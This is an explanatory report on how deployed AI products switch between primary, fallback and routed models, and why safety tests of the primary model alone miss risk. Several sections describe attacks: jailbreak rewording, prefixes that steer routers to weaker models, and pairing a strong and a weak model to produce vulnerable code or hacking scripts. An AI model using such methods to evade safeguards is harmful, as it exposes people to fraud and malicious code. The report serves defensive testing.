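# Safety testing of fallback and routed models in deployed AI systems, and minimum safety standards as release gates

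## How one AI product comes to answer with several models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using billions of numbers that its developer set during training. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or GitHub Copilot usually deal with a deployed system rather than a model alone. The system includes everything between a request and its answer: one or more models, the operator's standing instructions to them (the system prompt), automated safety checks, and tools such as web search. The product usually carries the name of one model, its primary model, and users tend to assume that this model writes every answer. It often does, but many products also have a fallback model, which answers when the primary model does not, and some have a router, which picks the model for each request.

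Product names hide much of this. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a group of models under one name, but many users took it for a single model, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, claims that the company deliberately blurred the meaning of "model". Public documentation can hardly establish a motive, but OpenAI did blur the term by presenting the router, the usage tiers and the safety training all as features of GPT-5.

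### From request to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email that looks as if it came from a bank and asks customers for their passwords. The application first combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the new message and perhaps a file or some search results into the model's input. A safety classifier then examines this input. The classifier is a separate automated check, often a small model, that flags or blocks requests or answers. It may examine much more than the user's last message. For Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists memory, connected services, web results and files among the things its classifiers review, so a passage in a document written by someone else can trigger a switch to another model.

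If the classifier flags nothing, the router (where there is one) picks a model, and the model writes an answer, perhaps calling a search engine or running code on the way. A classifier can still stop the answer partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens next for businesses that reach its models through an API, the interface one company's software uses to call another's. If the business has switched on Anthropic's automatic fallback and shows the answer as it is written, the fallback model receives the partial text and continues from it. If the business instead waits for the complete answer, the same fallback model starts over on the same request without seeing the partial text.

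The order of these stages varies between products, and many products lack one or two of them. Each path through the stages is a route, which consists of a particular model with its system prompt, classifiers, tools and settings. Changing any of those parts makes a new route, even if the model stays the same. A sample configuration in Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* sends a question to one of Meta's Llama models with a system prompt about being a friendly assistant. If that call fails, it sends the question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with no system prompt. Cloudflare presumably wanted to keep the example short, but a business that copied the pattern and kept its safety rules in the system prompt would lose those rules whenever a call to the primary model failed.

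### Why the model changes

Developers have a commercial reason to route questions between models, because a slow, expensive model is mostly worth using only for hard ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent, so typing "think hard about this" could change which model answered. The system card, the technical report that OpenAI published with the release, lists a main model and a thinking model, each with a mini version, plus a pro version of the thinking model. OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. The same question could therefore go to different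 models in August and September, even if no new model was released in between.

The Decoder reported that some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests towards cheaper models. OpenAI said that it had fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying users. In December 2025 it removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes this as a saving, which seems right, but the change also mattered for safety. OpenAI had been routing sensitive conversations, including those with users who showed signs of mental distress, to the reasoning model. It stopped doing so for free and Go users, partly on the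 ground that the new Instant model handled such conversations better. Only a test of that particular route, with Instant answering sensitive conversations, could show whether this was true.

ChatGPT has since moved away from the 2025 design. From August 2026, a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and longer-reasoned answers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that more effort should feel like the same model taking extra time. But the product still uses several models. By the autumn, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, four of the thinking levels used GPT-6 Sol and the top level used GPT-6 Astra, so a user who moved the slider all the way up changed models. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna.

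Usage limits also cause switches between models, and still do now that the router is gone. In 2025, free users who used up their GPT-5 allowance were moved to GPT-5 mini. Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before a mini version took over, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Under the autumn 2026 rules, subscribers on the $200 plan who reach their weekly GPT-6 Pro limit move automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. When users exhaust a thinking allowance, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model", without naming the model.

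Failover is a switch to another model because the first was unavailable, too slow or over its limit. Businesses often set this up in an AI gateway, software that sits between their application and the companies that supply the models. Zuplo's *Fallback Models* describes a typical setup. If the primary model returns a temporary error, loses its connection or takes longer than a set time (60 seconds by default, adjustable from 1 to 300), the gateway sends the request to a failure fallback. A separate quota fallback takes over once the application has used up its quota, and if that model fails too, the request goes to the failure fallback. Zuplo's sample settings name Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for failures and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for exhausted quotas, so an application built on Claude Opus 5.5 could answer with any of three models from two companies. Whoever manages the gateway can change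 either fallback on a web page, and the change takes effect within about a minute.

Whether a request moves to a fallback model can also depend on its format. Zuplo's full failover covers only requests in the widely used Chat Completions format. Requests in OpenAI's Responses format or Anthropic's Messages format move to the fallback only if the primary model keeps returning errors for too many requests, not if it crashes or times out. A team that tests failover with one format may learn nothing about how it works with another.

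A product can also switch models as a safety fallback, in which a classifier flags a request as risky and a model with less dangerous abilities answers it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, in early 2026 the company sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic from its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5 and its Opus models. When its classifiers flag a request to Opus 5.5 for, say, working attack code, Opus 4.8 may answer. A flagged virology question goes from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of sending them to a second model.

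Businesses that buy models from several developers add their own systems for switching between them. At the time of GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), the automatic mode in its coding assistant, Copilot, chose among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The mode first checks which models are running reliably, then estimates how much reasoning, code generation, bug diagnosis and tool use the task needs, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). Paying customers who use it get 10% off the cost of the models. People on individual plans may also get what GitHub calls evaluation models unless they opt out, according to its *Auto model selection*.

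An office administrator can change the model an application uses without changing the application itself. In September 2025 Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot Studio, a tool with which companies build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). If an administrator later disabled those models, every agent built on them would automatically switch to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Retiring an old model also moves agents to a different one, but more slowly. According to a Microsoft notice reposted as itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, agents still running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 May 2026 were due to move to Sonnet 4.6. Their makers had a month beforehand to test the newer model, and the move could be deferred once, for 30 days.

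All of these are switches between whole models, unlike "mixture of experts", which is a design within a single model. In a mixture of experts, some layers of the network contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating component sends each fragment of text to a few of them. The developer trains the gate and experts together and releases them as one model, so testing that model tests them together. The models in a routed product may come from different years or companies and have different safety training, so testing one provides little information about the others.

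### Who controls the switch and who hears of it

| Reason for the switch | Example | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and cost | OpenAI's GPT-5 router, August 2025 | OpenAI; paying users could select the thinking model | Users complained that routing was opaque |
| Usage limit | OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro allowance | OpenAI, which sets the limit and the replacement | When the allowance resets, if that information is available |
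| Outage, timeout or spent budget | Zuplo's gateway | The business that runs the application | Whatever the business chooses to show |
| Flagged request in a chat app | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic; the user can turn switching off | A notice, and a label with the model's name |
| Flagged request through the API | Anthropic's fallback setting | The business, which must opt in | Whatever the business chooses to show |
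| Choice among several suppliers | GitHub's Copilot Auto | GitHub, within limits set by the customer's administrators; the user can pick a model instead | The model's name, on hovering over the answer |

The rows where the business decides are the ones to worry about. Cloudflare returns a step number with each response (0 for the primary model, 1 for the next in line, and so on), and Anthropic's API response names the model that answered. This information goes to the application's software, so the user learns of the switch only if the business passes it on, which it may have no particular reason to do. Developers have also left gaps in notifying users. When OpenAI began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex traffic, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, with the other Codex clients to follow within days.

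What happens after a refusal also depends on the cloud host. A business using Anthropic's own API can have Anthropic automatically retry a refused request on another model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blocked request comes back as a refusal and the customer has to handle it. An ordinary gateway may not retry the request either, because Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, and the gateways above react to errors and timeouts. Anthropic's automatic fallback responds only to refusals by a classifier and leaves the customer to handle outages. A business that wants to cover both refusals and outages therefore needs two mechanisms and has to test the routes of both.

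### Attacks and refusals

A chatbot might refuse to write the fake bank email described earlier, but produce a usable one when the user asks instead for a scene in a play where a con man reads his latest email aloud. This rewording is a jailbreak, an input or method that gets a system to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, in its developer's interest, to find such weaknesses before somebody else does. OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5 thinking, with partners that included the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

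Testers express the result as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful output. If 14 of 200 attempts yield a usable email, the rate is 7%. That rate applies only to the route that handled the attempts, so a product with four routes has four attack success rates. These rates don't account for attempts to manipulate the router itself.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the system refuses a harmless request or downgrades it to a weaker model. For example, the system might refuse a trainer at the bank who asks for the telltale signs of a fake email. If it refuses or downgrades 6 of 100 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 6%. Anthropic accepts that ordinary security and life-sciences work can trigger its classifiers, and AWS warns customers that Claude Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. Testers need both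 the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, because a chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

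## Why testing only the primary model is not enough

Buyers, regulators and the developer usually want to know whether a product is safe. If the product has several routes, a low attack success rate on one of them doesn't settle that. The reasoning is short:

1. A safety test shows how a particular model behaved under the settings that the testers used.
2. In many products another model can answer instead, or the same model under other settings.
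3. A harmful answer does its damage whichever model wrote it.
4. So a good test result for the primary model does not establish that the product is safe.

This leaves open that the fallback model is perfectly safe, or even safer than the primary model. Nobody can tell until somebody tests it.

### How well the premises hold

Models can respond very differently to the same harmful requests. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on routers, used 250 prompts made from 50 harmful questions, each asked plainly and in four jailbreak versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 10.4, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open-source model, scored 76. These appear to be attack success rates in percent, in which case 26 prompts worked on GPT-4o and 190 on Mixtral. The routers in the study chose between these two models, so testing GPT-4o alone would have revealed very little about the system.

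A safety test of one model is not a reliable guide to others from the same company, even though they have more of their training in common. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models would write working hacking scripts. Opus and Sonnet refused at least 96% of the time, but the smaller Haiku complied with some of the requests. When each model first solved some related harmless tasks, Haiku produced a working script in 10.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Opus and none for Sonnet. Anthropic has since replaced all three models, and the gap between its current ones may be smaller. Still, small, cheap models like Haiku are natural choices for a fallback, as in Zuplo's sample settings.

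The effects of settings are harder to generalise about. A fallback model running without the system prompt, as in Cloudflare's sample configuration, may still refuse harmful requests because of its training. A tester would have to run the same requests with and without the prompt to find out whether it does.

The argument assumes that another model can answer, which is not true of some products. A company that runs one model with one system prompt, and shows an error message when that model fails, has only one route to test. The argument will apply to that product as soon as somebody adds a fallback in the gateway.

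A fake email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords does the same damage whether the primary model or the fallback wrote it. But a weaker model may write a less convincing email, or get a dangerous procedure wrong. The premise that the damage doesn't depend on which model answered therefore holds only for answers of equal quality, and a developer who thinks the fallback is too weak to do harm is disputing that premise.

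### A worked example

Suppose that the primary model gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests and the fallback to 20%, and that the fallback handles 5% of all traffic. Let f stand for the failure rate of a route and w for the share of harmful requests that the route handles, so that all the shares add up to 1. The average failure rate of the product is a weighted sum:

average = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

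Some people can steer a request to whichever route they like. For them the average is irrelevant, and the figure that counts is the highest failure rate among the routes they can reach:

worst route = max(f₁, f₂, …)

| Where harmful requests go | Calculation | Failure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To both models in the same proportions as other traffic | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% | 1.95% | How often does the product fail if the switch has nothing to do with what people ask? |
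| 80% to the fallback | 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 20% | 16.2% | How often does it fail if harmful requests are much likelier to cause a switch? |
| Wherever the sender chooses | max(1%, 20%) | 20% | How often does an attempt succeed for someone who can pick the route? |

A developer who tested only the primary model would report 1% in all three cases.

A fallback that takes only 5% of traffic can still receive 80% of harmful requests, because harmful requests are usually a small part of the total. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. The fallback handles 50,000 requests, which can easily include 800 of the harmful ones. A safety fallback would produce this pattern by design if its classifier caught 80% of harmful requests. Developers therefore need to measure w, the share of harmful requests that reach the fallback, instead of using the 5% from a traffic dashboard. Small errors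 in w matter because each extra percentage point adds 0.19 points to the average. To keep the average at or below 2%, a developer could let at most 5.3% of harmful requests through to this fallback.

The weighted sum is exact only if each failure rate f is measured on the kind of requests that the route receives. A classifier that catches crude requests and misses clever ones would send the fallback easier requests than the testers used, so the fallback's real failure rate might be below 20%. The worst-route figure understates the risk, because it assumes one attempt on one route. Someone who tries each request on both models succeeds whenever either model fails, which happens 20.8% of the time if the failures are independent. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once 67% of the time on the fallback, compared with about 5% on the primary model.

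### Objections

A fallback that rarely answers can still cause much of the harm. In the example it handles one request in twenty, yet even under the mildest assumption it produces just over half of the harmful answers (1 percentage point of the 1.95). Its use can also be concentrated in time. A fallback that runs only during outages and takes 5% of a year's traffic might answer everybody for about 18 days, and on those days the product's failure rate is 20%. The risk falls with the fallback's share of requests. If it handled 0.1% of them, chosen at random, the average failure rate would be 1.02%, and most people would reasonably stop worrying. But requests are chosen at random only if nobody can cause the switch on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues found that text placed in front of a request can change a router's choice.

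A better objection is that a weaker model can do less harm. In the hacking-script experiment, Mistral's models answered 99% of the time, but the smaller one, Mistral 7B, produced a working script in only 2.3% of cases. It would rank among the most dangerous models in the experiment by refusal rate, but slightly below Claude 3 Haiku by number of working scripts. Where a harm takes expertise, such as breaking into a well-defended network, replacing a strong model with a weak one may well reduce the harm, which is the idea behind safety fallbacks.

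Many harms require no expertise. Almost any chatbot can write a message that encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves. A weak model with a customer's file in its input can leak the file as completely as a strong one, and may be easier to trick into doing so. A fallback model's weakness therefore justifies skipping some tests at most, and only after someone has measured what the model can do.

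If one safety classifier checks every request and every answer, it can sometimes make the choice of model matter little, and a developer who has such a classifier should get credit for it. Suppose it stops 90% of the harmful answers from either model. The failure rates in the example drop to 0.1% and 2%, which is a big improvement, but the fallback's rate is still twenty times higher. The classifier also has to be on every route. If a gateway switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic's classifiers no longer apply. In a safety fallback, the input classifier has already flagged the request, so the outcome depends on the fallback model and any check of its answer.

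Finally, full testing is expensive and slow. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had 12,000 outputs to grade, and they used GPT-4 as the judge because experts would have been prohibitively expensive. In another, rate limits meant that testing a single strong model took days. A product with five models has five models to test singly and twenty ordered pairs, before anyone varies the system prompts or the tools. But a developer that skips a test because of its cost still doesn't know what the test would have shown. It can run a smaller suite on the lesser routes, remove some of them, or claim safety only for the routes it has tested, but it can't reasonably apply the primary model's score to the whole product.

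### Models that are safe alone and unsafe together

Even if the developer tests every model and every one passes, an attacker can use one model for the difficult part of a task and another for the harmful part. Jones and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. They built on Glukhov and colleagues, who had argued a year earlier that some malicious tasks consist entirely of harmless pieces, which a single censored model will solve one by one. Adding a weaker, more compliant model lets the attacker also get help with a piece that is openly harmful, provided it is easy.

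The attacker in this set-up has a collection of models. At each turn, the attacker looks at everything produced so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attack succeeds if an output meets a fixed definition of the harm within a set number of turns, and otherwise fails. If the collection contains only one model, this is an ordinary red-team test.

In the main experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security hole, of the kind someone might slip into a public software project. The researchers had 100 programming tasks, each with three possible holes. One task was a script for uploading files to a website, and one of its holes let the uploader put files outside the permitted folder. The strong model, one of the three Claude 3 models, wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention a hole. A weaker open-source model then added the hole.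 To check whether the pairing mattered, the researchers also gave each model the whole job in a single request, and then had each do both steps by itself.

Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on its own, and Claude 3 Opus never did. Together they reached 42.7%, apparently because Claude nearly always refused to work on the vulnerability, while Llama complied but rarely wrote a working program. Other pairings gained less. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus. Mixtral, at 25.3% alone, gained only six points with Opus and none with Haiku. Llama 2 13B reached just 4% with its best partner.

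GPT-4 graded these programs, and an AI model had also written the tasks, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the attack with image generators and graded the pictures themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a clothed person, and Stable Diffusion, an older open-source generator, edited the picture into a nude. For people in unrealistic settings, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time with either generator alone and 30% of the time with both.

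For hacking scripts, the weak model did the splitting itself by proposing three related but harmless tasks. The strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the real task. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% when paired with Opus. Combining models also worked better in a last experiment, on tweets meant to turn people against a politician, but GPT-4 played the people, so it is unclear whether the result applies to real voters.

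Most of these attacks used models from different companies, so no developer could prevent them by testing its own product. The results for pairs of Claude models are closer to the case of one product with several routes, and they are fairly reassuring. On the programs with security holes, no Claude pair had a success rate above 4%, and the rate was zero when Sonnet or Opus did the editing. On hacking scripts, Haiku did slightly better with Opus's help than with its own (13.1% against 10.8%), but the difference was within the margin of error. Combining routes within a product is probably a serious danger only if at least one of them is much more likely than the others to comply with harmful requests.

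In an ordinary conversation, a fallback model can receive work that a stronger primary model began. Suppose a user asks for a secure upload script, and the primary model writes a good one. The user then asks for a vulnerability to be added, a classifier flags the request, and the fallback receives it along with the earlier conversation. If the fallback complies, the user gets a better program than the fallback could have written alone. A test that starts the fallback on an empty conversation would miss this, so testers should also give it conversations that the stronger model began.

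Jones and colleagues generally found that the attacks worked better as either model improved, and they recommend repeating such tests after release, because each new model can be paired with existing ones. In later research on switching within a single system, Zhang and colleagues describe a "safety bypass", in which a user words a harmful request so that the router sends it to a laxer model. The attacker does not need to divide the task between models, and their actual success rate becomes the worst-route figure.

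### Forced downgrades in internet encryption

Web browsers had a problem with fallbacks long before chatbots did. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it and the server normally agree on the newest version of the encryption protocol (SSL, later called TLS) that both support. Some old servers couldn't handle an offer of a newer version, so browsers retried failed connections with an older one. But a network fault could trigger the retry even when the server wasn't old, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately, as Moeller and Langley (2015) explain in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*.

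Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. An attacker who controlled the network between browser and server could block every attempt to use a newer version until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. The attacker could then use a flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads its messages to decrypt the cookies that identify a logged-in user, using an average of 256 requests per byte. Even if the browser and server both supported a much better protocol, the user was only as safe as SSL 3.0. Möller (2014), in *This POODLE bites*, wrote on Google's security blog that SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old and that nearly all browsers still accepted it.

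The remedy was a marker that the browser adds when it retries with an older version. A server that receives the marker and supports a newer version refuses the connection, while a server that supports only the old version connects as before. Möller and colleagues also told browser makers to step down one version at a time, since skipping a version loses its better security. Six years after the marker became a proposed standard, Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, went further and prohibited fallback to those two versions. They reasoned that fewer fallback options leave less to attack or misconfigure.

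AI failover has a similar weakness. A user who finds a way to make requests time out, or who deliberately uses up a quota, may be able to choose the route. An engineer who relies on the 1.95% figure because they treat timeouts as random makes the same assumption that browser makers made before 2014. AI developers can also remove a fallback that nobody needs, which takes much less work than testing it.

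A switch to an older AI model is harder to classify as a downgrade than a switch to an older version of TLS. Each new version of TLS is more secure than the last, so a server can safely reject any version older than it needs. An older AI model, however, may be easier to jailbreak than a newer one but less capable of helping someone make weapons. A developer therefore has to compare the two models on each type of harm before deciding which switch to forbid.

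### A backup that engineers trust more than the main system

Control engineers have often designed systems in which the backup is the part they trust most. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture to let factories and military systems install new software without risking an accident. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple safety controller when the complex one is about to put the machine in a dangerous state. In the usual version, according to *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, engineers verify the safety controller and the switching logic but not the complex controller.

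*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives a toy example from Sha in which a system has two programs for sorting lists. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange items but not to add, change or delete them, and then runs a quick check that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

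The Boeing 777 uses a related principle. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle, so that switching to it is safe at any time.

The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the main system. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) compares it to an oxygen mask on an airliner, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but meets the same requirement of keeping passengers alive. A fallback model could likewise write duller answers than the primary model, provided that it met the same safety requirements. The paper's procedure for replacing a component is stricter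 than the one-minute change on a web page that Zuplo allows. The new component first receives live data while the system monitors its output without using it, and takes over only once that output has stabilised.

Not every Simplex design relies on a verified backup. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes both approaches and notes that either can give formal guarantees. In the approach based on runtime checks, the system always keeps a recently computed safe path it can return to. Engineers now also apply Simplex to machines controlled by neural networks, as in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), though the backup there is still a simple controller.

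Neither school's guarantee carries over to a fallback that is itself a language model, because nobody can prove that such a model will never give a harmful answer, and no check on a piece of advice is as decisive as checking that a list is in order. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, and the lesson from Simplex is to test the fallback at least as hard as the primary model, particularly if it takes over when something has already gone wrong. The closest thing to Sha's slow sorting program is a fixed, prewritten message that says the service can't answer and perhaps gives a helpline number. A developer can check every word of it, but it turns away every harmless request that reaches it, so using it for all of a product's fallbacks would cause over-refusal.

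## What experiments on routers have found

In a routed product, the router largely determines what share of harmful requests each model handles. Researchers have sent harmful requests through routers to see which models receive them, and have altered requests to see whether the routing changes.

Three of the four main studies used routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project that Ong and colleagues released in 2024, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to. Each of these routers chooses between a stronger, more expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one. It estimates the chance that the stronger model would give the better answer to a request q, and compares the estimate with a threshold α that the operator sets:

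use the stronger model if P(stronger model wins | q) ≥ α

Raising α saves money by sending more requests to the weaker model. The training data came from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question, and 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged. The labels record only which answer was preferred, so they don't show whether it was safe. The project offers four versions. One looks up similar past requests, and another uses matrix factorisation, which learns numerical profiles of models and requests. The other two are BERT, a small text classifier, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

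### Where harmful requests go

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) sent 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, through three of these routers, which chose between GPT-4o (the stronger model) and Mistral 7B (the weaker one). An AI judge found that Mistral complied with every request, while GPT-4o complied with none of the plainly worded ones. The last column of the table combines those compliance rates with the routers' choices.

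| Router | Harmful requests sent to GPT-4o | Implied attack success rate, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% |
| BERT | 8% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Two of the routers did much worse than a coin toss. A better router would have helped less against requests the researchers reworded to be persuasive, because GPT-4o complied with 60% of those.

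These routers were meant to save the stronger model for difficult work, but a request that is important to refuse can be easy to answer. They learned only to predict which model's answer people would prefer, which helps explain why they sent the stronger model so few dangerous requests. They also seem to have routed requests largely by subject. The matrix factorisation router sent all of a set of trivial arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, although Mistral could have answered them just as well. When the researchers added mathematical or programming keywords to requests about other subjects, 98% of the routing decisions changed on average. Such a router probably treats a harmful request written in a sentence or two of ordinary prose as an easy writing task. Some people who asked Chatbot Arena harmful questions may also have voted for whichever model answered, which would have trained the routers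 to favour the more compliant one.

Kassem and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. They report that 45 of the 48 harmful requests sent to Mistral closely resembled training examples, and suggest that someone may have planted the behaviour as a backdoor. Elsewhere they write that the training examples closest to AdvBench mostly favoured the stronger model, which would lead us to expect the opposite result. Settling the question would require labelling about 100,000 examples by category. The backdoor theory seems unnecessary, since ordinary voting habits could produce the same bias.

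Zhang and colleagues report figures that support the main finding, although they don't discuss it. The matrix factorisation router gave their harmful requests a median estimate of 0.10, against 0.16 to 0.26 for three sets of ordinary questions. BERT also rated the harmful requests lower than all three ordinary sets. An operator who set the threshold using ordinary questions, which is the natural way to do it, would therefore send more than half of these harmful requests to the weaker model. The other two routers rated harmful requests within the ordinary range, which fits the even split that Llama 3 8B produced in the earlier study.

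Kassem and colleagues also found differences between two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock service. One chose between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sent only 10% of the harmful requests to Sonnet. The other chose between two sizes of Llama 3 and sent 69% to the larger. The researchers didn't report how often these models complied, so the shares alone don't show how much harm either router would have allowed.

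All of these models are old. A cheap model from 2026 would probably refuse most of the plainly worded AdvBench requests, so the 96% figure is not a reliable estimate for current products. The routing bias could persist, though, because it comes from how developers train the router. A developer can check for it at little expense by sending a few hundred harmful requests through the router and counting how many go to each model.

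### Steering a request on purpose

Zhang and colleagues distinguished three harms that manipulated routing can cause and measured each on the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the stronger model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weaker. In each case, the attacker adds text before a request. The results below are for an attacker who can see the router's estimates. The share moved is the proportion of requests bound for one model that the added text diverted to the other.

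| Harm | Who adds the text | Share moved, across the four routers | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Someone who intercepts another user's request | 86–99% to GPT-4o | GPT-4o's share of requests rose from 50% to 99.6% |
| Lower quality | Someone who intercepts another user's request | 10–95% to Mixtral | The score on school maths problems fell from 38.0 to 15.1 |
| Weaker safety | The user | 9–92% to Mixtral | Harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4% |

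The safety threat is the most realistic of the three because the user needs no access to other people's traffic. Someone who can intercept and rewrite another person's requests could do more harm to them than change which model answers.

For the safety experiment, the researchers set the threshold so that about half of their 250 prompts went to each model before any manipulation. Their starting point therefore could not show the bias that Kassem and colleagues had found. On their own, the two models gave harmful answers to 10.4% and 76% of prompts, so an even split should produce 43.2%. The four routers produced between 40.4% and 45.2%. After the manipulation, the matrix factorisation router sent 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral, which should produce 73.5% harmful answers, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The weighted sum of the routes' failure rates thus predicted the whole system's failure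 rate very well, and an attacker who could steer this router got close to the worst route's rate of 76%.

The other routers were harder to exploit. With BERT, harmful answers rose only from 45.2% to 52.4%, and with Llama 3 8B they fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate above 80% for rerouting attacks, but that figure fits the attacks on cost much better than the attacks on safety. The safety attacks averaged about 42% across the four routers, even when the attacker could see the estimates. They attribute this to the added text, which tends to make a request look complex. Routers send complex requests to the stronger model, so some attempts to reach the weaker model backfired.

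The attack can also work without knowledge of the router. A version that relied on a language model's description of the kinds of request each model receives raised the share of harmful answers from 42.8% to 63.7% on the matrix factorisation router. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the share from 40.4% to 50.8%, doing more damage than the version that used knowledge of the router.

A year earlier, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, had concentrated on raising costs. They used an automated search to find short runs of meaningless text that could be added to the front of any request to redirect it. With full access to the router, they moved an average of 94% of the requests bound for the weaker model to the stronger one. Text they developed on one router still moved 70% on a different one. The answers were about as good as before, and sometimes better because a stronger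 model had written them.

Results on commercial services were mixed. Shafran and colleagues moved 79–91% of the eligible requests on Unify, which raised the cost of their test questions by a factor of 1.7, but only 15–21% on NotDiamond in a similar set-up. With 9 of their 40 texts, OpenRouter sent every request to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost. The other 31 texts had no effect. They dropped a fourth service, Martian, because it appeared to ignore their list of permitted models and return the same answers whatever they selected, and they reported this to the company as an apparent bug. Testers therefore can't assume that a router follows its settings.

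The same search can divert requests to the weaker model. On three of the open-source routers, it diverted 9% to 80% of the requests bound for the stronger model, depending on the router and the type of question. On Llama 3 8B, it diverted at most 5%. Shafran and colleagues didn't test whether this produced more harmful answers, but Zhang and colleagues later did.

Keeping a router's design secret is a poor defence, because attacks developed on one router can work on others. In tests of attacks meant to raise costs, Zhang and colleagues found that most of their attack texts worked more than 60% of the time in over half of the combinations of router and question type. Having the four routers vote on each request didn't help, because the same text misled most of them at once.

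### Filtering out manipulated requests

The simplest defence is to reject requests that look unnatural. In one example from Shafran and colleagues, such a filter caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. They then searched for text that looked more natural, and the filter caught none of it. The new text was usually somewhat less effective at changing the route, but still worked more than half the time.

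RerouteGuard, Zhang and colleagues' defence, is a small classifier that compares each new request with four normal ones. It decides whether the two requests in each pair are of the same kind, and if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation, it blocks the new request before it reaches the router. The check takes about 0.009 seconds. In the main tests, RerouteGuard caught nearly all altered requests and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

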